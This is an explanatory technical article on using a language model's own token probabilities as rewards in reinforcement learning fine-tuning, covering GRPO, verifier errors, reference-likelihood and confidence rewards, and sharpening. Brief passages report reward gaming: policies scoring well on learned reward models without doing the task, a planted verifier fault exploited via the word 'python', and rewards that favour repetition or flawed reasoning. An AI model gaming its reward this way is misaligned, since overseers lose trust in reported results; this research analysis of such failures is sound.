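# Limits of a language model's own likelihoods as a reward in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

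## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning uses a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes several responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use this stage mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. For these tasks, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The reward usually comes from a verifier, which is separate from the model and checks whether the final answer is correct.

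In 2025, several research groups published methods that drop the verifier and compute the reward, called a likelihood reward, from the probabilities a language model gives to text. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) distinguishes reference-likelihood rewards, which use the probability of a known answer, from confidence rewards, which use the model's certainty about its own output. Judging either kind requires some understanding of token probabilities and the training step that uses the reward.

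### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, which add up to 1. To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

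The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the policy responds with the three tokens "It is Paris", giving "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.8. The response then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The first token accounts for most of the reduction, because the response could as well have opened with "The" or "Paris". The probability of a response therefore depends on its wording as well as its content.

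These products shrink quickly as texts get longer. A text of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithms of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 are about −0.69, −0.11 and −0.22, so the log-probability of "It is Paris" is about −1.02. For the 300-token text it is about −31.6, which a computer can handle easily. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable text.

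A sum of log-probabilities still penalises length, because every token with a probability below 1 lowers it. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. The per-token average is −0.34 for "It is Paris", which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71, and −0.105 for the long text. However, averaging can hide a very unlikely token in a long text. If one of the 300 tokens had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the average would fall only from −0.105 to −0.128.

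Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are before the software draws a token. The formula multiplies each probability by its logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Four equally probable tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, and people call the model sure. Even when entropy is low, the drawn token can have a low log-probability. If the software draws one of the 0.01 tokens, that token's log-probability is −4.6, while the entropy at that position is still 0.17.

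### One training step

A widely used recipe, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For one question the training software samples a group of responses from the policy, 64 of them in that paper. It scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around their average. The result is the advantage of the response:

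advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training raises the log-probability of the tokens in that response if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Two further terms in the formula keep the change small. One cuts off the gain from moving a token's probability too far in a single step, and the other penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

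Only differences within the group matter here. Four made-up rewards show it:

| Rewards of four responses | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 10.2, 10.4, 10.6, 10.8 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.502, 0.504, 0.506, 0.508 | −0.003, −0.001, 0.001, 0.003 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
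| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |

Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Shrinking the differences between rewards a hundredfold also changes nothing, because the division rescales any spread to the same size. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this division for weighting questions unequally according to their difficulty. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the third group in the table would produce an update a hundredth the size of the first group's.

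The last row is common in practice when rewards can only be 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with such rewards the GRPO update for one question is a contrast between the correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight responses, that multiplier is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all or none are. From the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect, and so produce no update. A likelihood reward is graded, so two different chains of thought will almost never receive the same value. Nearly every group therefore produces an update, even if the responses differ only in phrasing and not in the quality of their reasoning.

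In the standard version of the training step, all tokens of a response share one advantage, so a false reasoning step in an above-average response is reinforced as much as the sound steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but this requires a second model to do the scoring.

### The verifier's 0 or 1

The usual reward is a simple check of the final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which did much to popularise this approach, the policy writes its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the reference answer, which is supplied with the question and taken as correct. For programming problems, software runs the policy's program against prepared tests. A second rule rewards the use of the required format. The developers deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, and they avoided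 learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies find ways to score well on such models without doing the task well. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, even though the reward did not assess the reasoning.

Verifiers make mistakes, and with group comparison some kinds of mistake harm training much more than others. Suppose a verifier wrongly rewards 10% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. Subtracting the group average removes the constant part of the error and leaves the true signal at 70% of its strength. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far worse. In an arithmetic experiment cited in the survey, researchers planted a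 fault in the verifier so that the word "python" could trigger an undeserved reward, and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Once the model's parameters are fixed, a likelihood reward depends only on the text being scored, so any error in it depends on features of that text and is not random in the survey's sense. Whether a policy can produce those features on demand is a separate, empirical question.

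### Why look for a substitute

Many questions have no verifier. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real examinations had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The share was 45.4% for questions drawn from many subjects. Long proofs are even harder to check because they have no short answer to compare, and in creative writing several different responses may all be good.

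Even where a rule applies, it may be too strict. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on a broad set of questions and found that they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers, although almost all the answers they accepted were correct. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule accepted 22.2% of about 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, so this figure measures the rule's agreement with a language model rather than with people.

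The second reason is the cost of labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new training question needs its own answer, test or human judgement, and that these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Labelling individual reasoning steps takes even more work, and the labels can be unreliable even when annotators are careful. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of step labels by trained annotators, are wrong.

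The two families of likelihood reward address these problems to different degrees. A reference-likelihood reward needs no verifier but still needs a reference answer for every question, while a confidence reward needs neither a verifier nor reference answers.

Another option is to train a second language model as the verifier. *General-Reasoner* did this and reached 78.7% agreement with Gemini, compared with 22.2% for the rule. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to look for flaws in whole proofs, so the reward no longer depends on the final answer. But learned verifiers tend to accept incorrect responses, whereas rules tend to reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on one mathematics test set, a language model used as verifier accepted 33.6% of the incorrect responses, while a rule accepted none. A likelihood reward needs no extra model, which is a large part of its appeal.

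### Correct answers, sound reasoning and calibration

A final-answer check, a test of the reasoning and a measure of confidence assess different things, and one small problem can show the difference. For example, a model might be asked, "What is the largest number x for which x² = 5x?" One response moves everything to one side, writes x(x − 5) = 0, concludes that x is 0 or 5, and answers 5. This reasoning is sound because every step is true or justified by what precedes it.

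Another response divides both sides by x, states that x = 5 is the only solution, and answers 5. Dividing by x is valid only if x is not zero, so the response misses the solution x = 0. This is a subtle reasoning error, a false or unjustified step in fluent text that a quick reading or a check of the final answer would miss. The response is a flawed positive because its final answer is correct but its reasoning is not sound. A verifier gives both responses a 1. Rewarding the habit of dividing this way does harm even when the answer is correct, because the same step would have led to a wrong answer if the question had asked for the smallest such number.

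Flawed positives do not appear to be rare. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define them in *FAPO* as responses that match the reference answer but contain at least one logically invalid step, such as guessing the answer. They found that 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were flawed. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary final-answer reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30%.

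Another language model, Qwen3-32B, produced the labels behind these percentages, and people checked only selected cases. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical as judges and object to minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction, so the true percentages could well be lower. The flat trend during training is perhaps more informative, because a judge with a constant bias would probably still detect a large improvement. One would also expect a flat trend if the reward treats flawed and sound responses alike.

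A model is calibrated when its stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 each and about 80 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and does not guarantee that any one of them is correct. Calibration on final answers also does not extend to the steps that led to them, so the response that divided by x could belong to a perfectly calibrated set.

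Yang and colleagues warn that neither a text's log-probability nor its entropy is a probability of being correct, unless calibration or outside evidence makes it one. The numbers in the France example measure how predictable each token was to the model, given the text before it. Predictable text may well be true, since a model trained on a great deal of mostly accurate text will find many true continuations the most predictable. But text may also be predictable because its phrasing is familiar, or because it repeats a mistake that is common in the training text. Human approval is different from correctness, because a reader can approve of a flawed argument or dislike a sound one. The central question is when a text's likelihood also indicates that an argument is sound, or that a person would approve of it.

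## Rewards from the probability of a known answer

A reference-likelihood reward scores a chain of thought by the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after it, so the training software does not need to check any answer that the policy generates. If the chain leads towards the right answer, that probability should be high.

### One pass through the model

For each question, the software samples a chain of thought from the policy. It then removes the policy's answer, or stops the policy just before it writes one, and inserts the reference answer. It runs the resulting text through the policy to get the probability of each token in the reference answer. This scoring takes only one run of the model because all the tokens are known in advance, whereas generating an answer takes one run per token because each token depends on the ones before it.

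Inserting the answer at the wrong point after the reasoning may produce a token sequence that the policy would never have written, because tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can divide the same characters differently depending on what comes next. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a method named VeriFree that joins the reasoning and the answer one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer, where no token in the vocabulary can span the boundary. When they split the text after the complete tag instead, training became unstable.

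### From token probabilities to a reward

Most reference answers have several tokens, and the methods differ mainly in how they combine the probabilities. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the reference answer's n tokens after one chain of thought. P₁ to P_G are the probabilities of the whole reference answer after each of the G chains in a group.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
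| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | VeriFree |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | RLPR |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | plain log-probability reward |
| Group log-mean | log [(P₁ + P₂ + … + P_G) / G] | JEPO |

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, argue that the sequence probability is too sensitive to small changes, such as a synonym in the reference answer. They give the example of a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 after one chain and 0.05 after another, while the other two tokens stay at 0.7 and 0.9:

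| Reward | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Mean token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The products differ fivefold and the means by about 2.5%, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Only one token's probability changes in this example, and both the product and the mean rise linearly with it. The two rewards therefore give identical advantages in any group whose responses differ only in that token's probability.

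The product and the mean of the reference tokens' probabilities can rank reasoning chains differently when several tokens vary. Suppose one chain gives the three reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4 each. The second chain has the higher product (0.064 against 0.0081), but the first has the higher mean (0.60 against 0.40). One very improbable token lowers the mean much less than the product. This makes the mean a better reward if that token is a matter of wording, but a worse one if it is the only token that carries the content of the answer.

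The mean worked much better in Yu and colleagues' experiments. On TheoremQA, a set of science questions that require applying theorems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% before training, 55.4% after training with the mean, and 33.5% after training with the sequence probability. Their training data included long reference answers, which are more likely to contain at least one very improbable token. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens.

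The log-probability ranks the chains for a question in the same order as the sequence probability but changes the distances between them. Raising the sequence probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69. A log-probability reward therefore gives far more weight than the sequence probability does to differences among chains that leave the reference answer very unlikely.

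JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, softens this effect by averaging the probabilities over the group before taking the logarithm. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one chain and 0.001 after another, the average of the log-probabilities is −3.51, while the logarithm of the average probability is −0.80. The second figure better reflects how likely the policy is to reach the answer when it draws a chain at random, and the estimate improves as the group grows.

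JEPO scores each chain by subtracting the log-mean of the other chains. In this example, the good chain scores +6.1 and the bad one −0.7, whereas a plain log-probability reward with the same kind of subtraction would give +6.8 and −6.8. JEPO therefore penalizes a bad chain only slightly as long as another chain in the group succeeds.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also list NOVER, a method that uses a geometric mean of per-token perplexities. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so NOVER, as described, depends on the log-probability per token.

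### Subtracting the score without reasoning

The reference answer can have a high probability even when the reasoning did not help, because the answer may be easy to guess from the question or consist mostly of predictable words. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a second score by placing the reference answer directly after the question, with no chain of thought. They subtract this baseline from the first score and set any negative result to 0. If the reference answer scores 0.7 with the chain of thought and 0.6 without it, the reward is 0.1.

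The baseline is the same for every response to a question, and GRPO ignores any constant that all rewards in a group share. Subtracting the baseline would therefore change nothing on its own, so the effect must come from setting negative results to 0. If the baseline is 0.3 and four chains score 0.1, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards become 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the method no longer distinguishes between the two chains that made the answer harder to predict. If all four score below the baseline, every reward is 0 and the question produces no update.

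The correction also interacts with a filter that drops questions whose rewards vary little. When the policy can guess an answer with a probability of 0.95, no reward can exceed 0.05, and the filter will probably remove the question. Without the baseline correction, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points on TheoremQA and by 2.4 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions. Measuring whether the chain made the answer more predictable is better than measuring whether the answer is predictable. But an invalid argument for the right answer can also make that answer more predictable.

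### The link to exact-match checking

If the reference answer has a sequence probability of 0.8 after a given chain, the policy would write exactly that answer 80% of the time. A verifier that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else would therefore give an average reward of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Zhou and colleagues prove that whenever only one string counts as correct, the probability the model assigns to that string equals the expected exact-match reward, and the two rewards give the same training update on average. Computing the probability directly makes the update less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to sample.

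Sampling many answers after the same chain and checking each would therefore give at least as much information about the reasoning as the sequence probability does. In the earlier example of x² = 5x, "5" is a highly probable next token after both the sound and the flawed response. If its probability is 0.98 in both cases, the two responses get the same reward. The log-probability has the same limitation, because it ranks chains in the same order as the sequence probability.

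The reward counts the probability of only one wording of the answer, whereas a good verifier would also accept equivalent ones. Suppose the policy gives "1/2" a probability of 0.6 and "0.5" a probability of 0.35, and the reference answer is "0.5". The policy would be right 95% of the time, but the reward is 0.35. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers, but Tang and colleagues point out that this means listing them all, which takes a lot of computation and is often impossible.

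For short answers, using only one reference answer per question seems to lose little accuracy. Zhou and colleagues collected several equivalent correct answers for each question in a mathematics set and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them. The extra answers improved accuracy only slightly.

With more complicated answers, the likelihood of the reference does not always rise with the rate of correct answers. Tang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models on mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their rule-based checker could not handle. With an ordinary 0-or-1 reward, accuracy on new problems rose, but the likelihood of the reference answers did not. Their explanation is that the 0-or-1 reward raises the combined probability of all acceptable answers, so the dataset's particular wording does not necessarily become more likely.

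### A scorer that changes during training

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a number from outside the policy. A reference-likelihood reward depends on the same parameters that training adjusts, so training can raise it in two ways. It can make high-scoring chains more probable, or it can make the reference answer more probable after the chains that the policy already writes. For the log-probability reward, the update has one term for each:

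update = log P(answer | question, chain) × ∇ log P(chain | question) + ∇ log P(answer | question, chain)

"Answer" is the reference answer, the vertical bar means "given", and ∇ is the change in the parameters that raises the quantity after it fastest. The first term is the usual reinforcement learning update, with the log-probability as the reward. In practice, implementations first subtract an average over other responses in the group from this reward, as in GRPO. The second term is ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model to reproduce a given text. No reward multiplies this term, so it pushes the policy towards the reference answer after every chain, good or bad.

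Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with a counting problem in which the chain of thought concludes that 7 apples remain, but the reference answer is 6. The second term trains the policy to write "6" after reasoning that leads to 7, which weakens the connection between the reasoning and the answer. In VeriFree, the reward is the probability of the reference answer, so the second term is also multiplied by that probability. If "6" has a probability of 0.02 after the faulty chain, the term's effect is only 2% as strong. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this is one reason VeriFree did better than earlier log-probability methods. The multiplication gives less protection when the faulty chain assigns the reference answer a high probability, as may happen when the reasoning error is subtle.

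Tang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. On short mathematics answers, their method worked best when they multiplied the second term by 0.01 or less. They suspect that a larger weight leads the policy to memorise the answers regardless of the chain. RLPR leaves out the second term and applies its reward to the whole response, including the policy's own final answer, so training can make a response with a wrong answer more probable if the reference answer scored above average following its reasoning.

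Because the policy computes the reward, the same chain can receive different rewards at different points in training. After the apple chain, the policy might assign "6" a probability of 0.02 at first and 0.3 a few hundred updates later. A rising average reward may therefore mean that the chains have improved, or that the policy has become more likely to write the reference answers regardless of the chain. Rescoring early and late chains with one frozen copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

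Zhou and colleagues report that during training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the reference answers had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They conclude that this probability is a good indicator of reasoning ability. However, the correlation is across successive stages of one training run, and both quantities rise as training proceeds. It does not show whether, for a given question, the chains with higher rewards contain better reasoning.

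### The case from benchmarks

The best argument for these rewards is that they work, at least when judged by final answers. Yu and colleagues trained three models with RLPR on general questions and compared them with models trained on an ordinary rule-based reward of 0 or 1. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, four on general subjects and three on mathematics.

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based 0-or-1 reward | RLPR |
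|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

Qwen's roughly 77,000 training questions excluded mathematics, yet its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63% to 78%. RLPR also did better than General-Reasoner, which uses a separately trained verifier and averaged 52.0%. VeriFree averaged 49.4%, but Yu and colleagues got this figure by rerunning the method themselves on a model for which VeriFree's developers had published no results.

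In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, VeriFree performed about as well as training with a learned verifier. It raised the MMLU-Pro accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with the verifier reached 65.9%. The 1.7-billion-parameter version reached 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier.

RLPR has the advantage of matching a verifier without needing one, but the evidence that it is better than a rule is weaker. Its lead over the rule is about one point for Qwen and less for Gemma. When Yu and colleagues removed the filter that drops questions with little variation in reward, Qwen's accuracy with RLPR on TheoremQA and Minerva fell to 52.5% and 55.1%, almost the same as the 52.2% and 54.9% it reached with the rule. The lead is larger for Llama, but the comparison is less even because the rule-based training used the filter for Qwen and not for Llama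 or Gemma.

Accuracy gains also show little about the reasoning, because a benchmark that marks final answers counts a flawed positive as a success, as the reward does. With VeriFree, accuracy could easily rise while the share of flawed positives stays level, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and the benchmark results would not show that it had. Yu and colleagues did have people judge the correctness of some responses in a separate test of the reward, but they used language models to help mark the benchmark answers.

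### Short answers and long proofs

The most systematic comparison comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who trained two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. They used four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain about 7,000 and 39,000 mathematics problems with short answers. Alpaca and NuminaProof each have about 50,000 training examples with long answers that no simple rule can check. Alpaca contains general instructions with model responses, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs that the team extracted from a larger collection.

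For the short answers, the researchers measured greedy accuracy, which is the success rate when the model always takes the most probable token, and sampled accuracy, which is the rate when it draws tokens according to their probabilities. They also measured how well the model predicts the reference answer after its chain of thought, using perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that a typical token of the reference answer had a probability of 1/2, and lower is better. The results below are averages of two training runs with 32 responses per question.

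| Model and dataset | Measure | 0-or-1 reward | Sequence probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | greedy accuracy | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| | sampled accuracy | 41.4% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| | perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | greedy accuracy | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| | sampled accuracy | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| | perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | greedy accuracy | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% |
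| | sampled accuracy | 28.5% | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| | perplexity | 16.9 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | greedy accuracy | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% |
| | sampled accuracy | 38.6% | 36.8% | 25.8% |
| | perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 1.8 |

The three rewards give similar greedy accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the likelihood rewards are slightly better than the 0-or-1 reward. This holds for most of the table, but the log-probability reward is marginally less accurate for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With only 4 responses per question, the log-probability reward was less accurate than the 0-or-1 reward in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. JEPO, which they tested only with 4 responses per question, showed no clear advantage in greedy accuracy over the plain log-probability reward.

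The resulting policies differ in sampled accuracy and perplexity. The log-probability reward heavily penalizes very small probabilities, so it teaches the policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer. This produces low perplexity, and the most probable answer is still right about as often as with the other rewards. But sampling sometimes draws a less probable answer, which makes accuracy 9 to 14 points lower than with greedy decoding.

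The sequence probability does not work as a reward for long answers. Before training, the Llama model's average log-probability on the reference proofs was −1.29 per token, so a 300-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. The differences between chains are equally tiny, and the training algorithm in this comparison does not enlarge them because it subtracts an average without dividing by the standard deviation. Llama's perplexity on the proofs stayed at 3.62 during training.

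### How the chain of thought disappeared

The log-probability reward improved the prediction of long answers, but the reasoning disappeared during training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to write the reference answer directly after the question. The lengths below include formatting, which takes up 5 tokens even when there is no reasoning.

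| Model and dataset | Chain length before training | Chain length after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 tokens | 9 tokens | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Together, the lengths and perplexities suggest that reinforcement learning had turned into supervised fine-tuning, and the proof scores support this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored the proofs after one sampled chain and also took the log-mean over 32 chains. The log-mean would have been higher if some chains had made a proof noticeably more probable than others did. For Llama, both scores were −1.1124 per token, so it made practically no difference which chain came before the proof.

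The reward itself favoured shorter chains of thought. Before training, the reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after a chain. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also generated 1,000 chains for each of 100 questions and found that, for the same question, shorter chains tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability. Training compares responses to the same question, so it pushed towards shorter chains. On the short-answer mathematics problems, the chains also became shorter at first, but they recovered their length as training continued. With the sequence probability as the reward, the chains did not shorten at first on these problems, and the relation between length and reward was slightly positive.

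Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the chains of thought did not recover on long answers. Useful long chains may take more training, because a single reward gives little information about which of several hundred tokens helped. Short chains would then do better early in training and lose their advantage later. But this explanation does not account for why the dip occurs only with log-probabilities, and if it were right, a penalty on short chains should solve the problem. They tried such a penalty, as well as a stronger pull towards the original model. Both kept the chains longer, but the reference answers became less probable.

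They also considered whether the models were not used to writing a long answer after a chain of thought. To test this, they trained Llama to predict the reference proofs after its own chains before starting reinforcement learning. The chains then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning. They also suggest that a long answer may give the model room to do the necessary computation internally as it writes, which would make a separate chain unnecessary, and propose testing this with answers of intermediate length.

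The way the software scores a proof may also contribute. The policy predicts each token of the reference proof from everything before it, including the proof's earlier steps. By the fifth line, it has four correct lines to continue from, which it would not have with a one-number answer, so its own chain of thought may add little.

Tang and colleagues obtained a more favourable result. Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues note, that training lasted about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so the chain of thought may begin to help only after much more computation. Tang and colleagues describe the chains for proofs as high-level outlines. When they removed the supervised term from the update, the 70-billion-parameter model levelled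 off at a worse likelihood, which suggests that much of the improvement came from training directly on the reference proofs.

Neither group had people grade proofs written by the trained models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results on proofs all measure how well the policy predicts the reference proof. Tang and colleagues say they did not evaluate generated proofs because long answers were hard to assess even for the most capable models of the time. A model could score well on this measure by learning the usual style and structure of proofs in the dataset, while a valid proof by a different route would get no credit. The two studies therefore disagree about whether a chain of thought helps to predict an existing proof, and neither establishes whether it helps the model to write a correct one.

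## Rewards from a model's confidence in its own text

A confidence reward scores a sampled response using the next-token probabilities that the policy computed while generating it. This approach assumes that the policy's more confident responses are more often correct. If so, training that increases the policy's confidence should also increase its accuracy.

### Four measures of confidence

Most methods use one of four formulas. In the table, the response has n tokens, V is the vocabulary size, pₜ is the policy's distribution over the vocabulary at position t, and yₜ is the token sampled there.

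| Reward | Formula | Text with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over positions of −log V − (1/V) × (sum of log pₜ(v) over all tokens v) | text in which the policy gives almost the whole vocabulary a probability near zero at every position |
| Token-level entropy | −(average over positions of the entropy of pₜ) | text in which one token is almost certain at every position |
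| Trajectory log-probability | (log p₁(y₁) + … + log pₙ(yₙ)) / n | text made of almost certain tokens, of any length |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × … × pₙ(yₙ) | the single most probable response, usually a short one |

Self-certainty measures how far the policy's distribution over tokens is from a uniform one, in which all tokens are equally probable. It uses a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The formula gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so the many tokens with tiny probabilities largely determine the score.

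Self-certainty and entropy can therefore give opposite rankings of how confident a policy is. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001 have a higher entropy, 0.62, so the next token is less predictable. But their self-certainty is also higher, at 2.46, because two of the tokens have a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01.

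Also, neither measure depends on which token was sampled, so an improbable mistake doesn't lower the reward at that position, though it may make the policy less confident about later tokens.

The sequence probability and the averages treat length differently. Suppose one response is a two-token guess with a probability of 0.5 for each token, and another is a 200-token solution with 0.99 for each token. The guess has the higher sequence probability (0.25 against 0.13), but the solution has the higher average log-probability (−0.01 against −0.69).

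Rewarding the average log-probability per token instead encourages repetition, because a policy that has already written a phrase several times can predict the next repetition almost perfectly. If a 100-token solution averages −0.3 per token and the policy then adds 900 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.039.

### Why training strengthens the first preference

The theory is clearest for majority voting, which is closely related to these rewards. Majority voting samples several responses to a question, finds the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the rest. The formula doesn't include token probabilities, but in a large sample the most common answer is the one the policy is most likely to give.

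He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what happens when training repeats this over many rounds. In each round, training aims to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the policy at the start of the round)

The number β sets the strength of the regularisation, which is the pull back towards the earlier policy. The best policy for this objective has a known form. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where e is about 2.718, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With majority voting, the factor is e^(1/β) for responses with the favoured answer and 1 for all others. If the favoured answer has a share p of the probability at the start of the round, its new share is

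new share = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If the favoured answer starts with a share of 0.40 and β = 1, the formula gives it a share of 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60) = 0.64 after one round. The next two rounds raise its share to 0.83 and then 0.93. A wrong answer would gain share just as fast as a right one, because the formula uses the answer's share and not its correctness. Moving probability onto outputs that the policy already favoured is called sharpening.

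Real training takes a single step per round and does not reach the optimum. He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

Training multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the majority answer by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another do not change. Suppose the majority answer is correct and 30% of the probability on those responses is on flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning). In the limit, the policy always gives the correct answer, but 30% of its responses are still flawed positives. In this idealised setting, majority voting can improve accuracy without improving the reasoning behind correct answers.

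The convergence to 1 also depends on each round starting from the latest policy. If the penalty measured the distance from the original policy instead, the optimum in the example would stay at 0.64. But this protection depends on β being large. With β = 0.005, which He and colleagues tested, the factor is e²⁰⁰ and the optimum is practically 1. In their experiments, penalizing distance from the original model with this β delayed the collapse of majority-voting training by only about 40 steps. Their default runs had no such penalty.

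The theorem was tested on four mathematics problems, with a separate training run for each and 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer's share started between 7% and 15% and rose to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and the majority answer stayed the same throughout each run.

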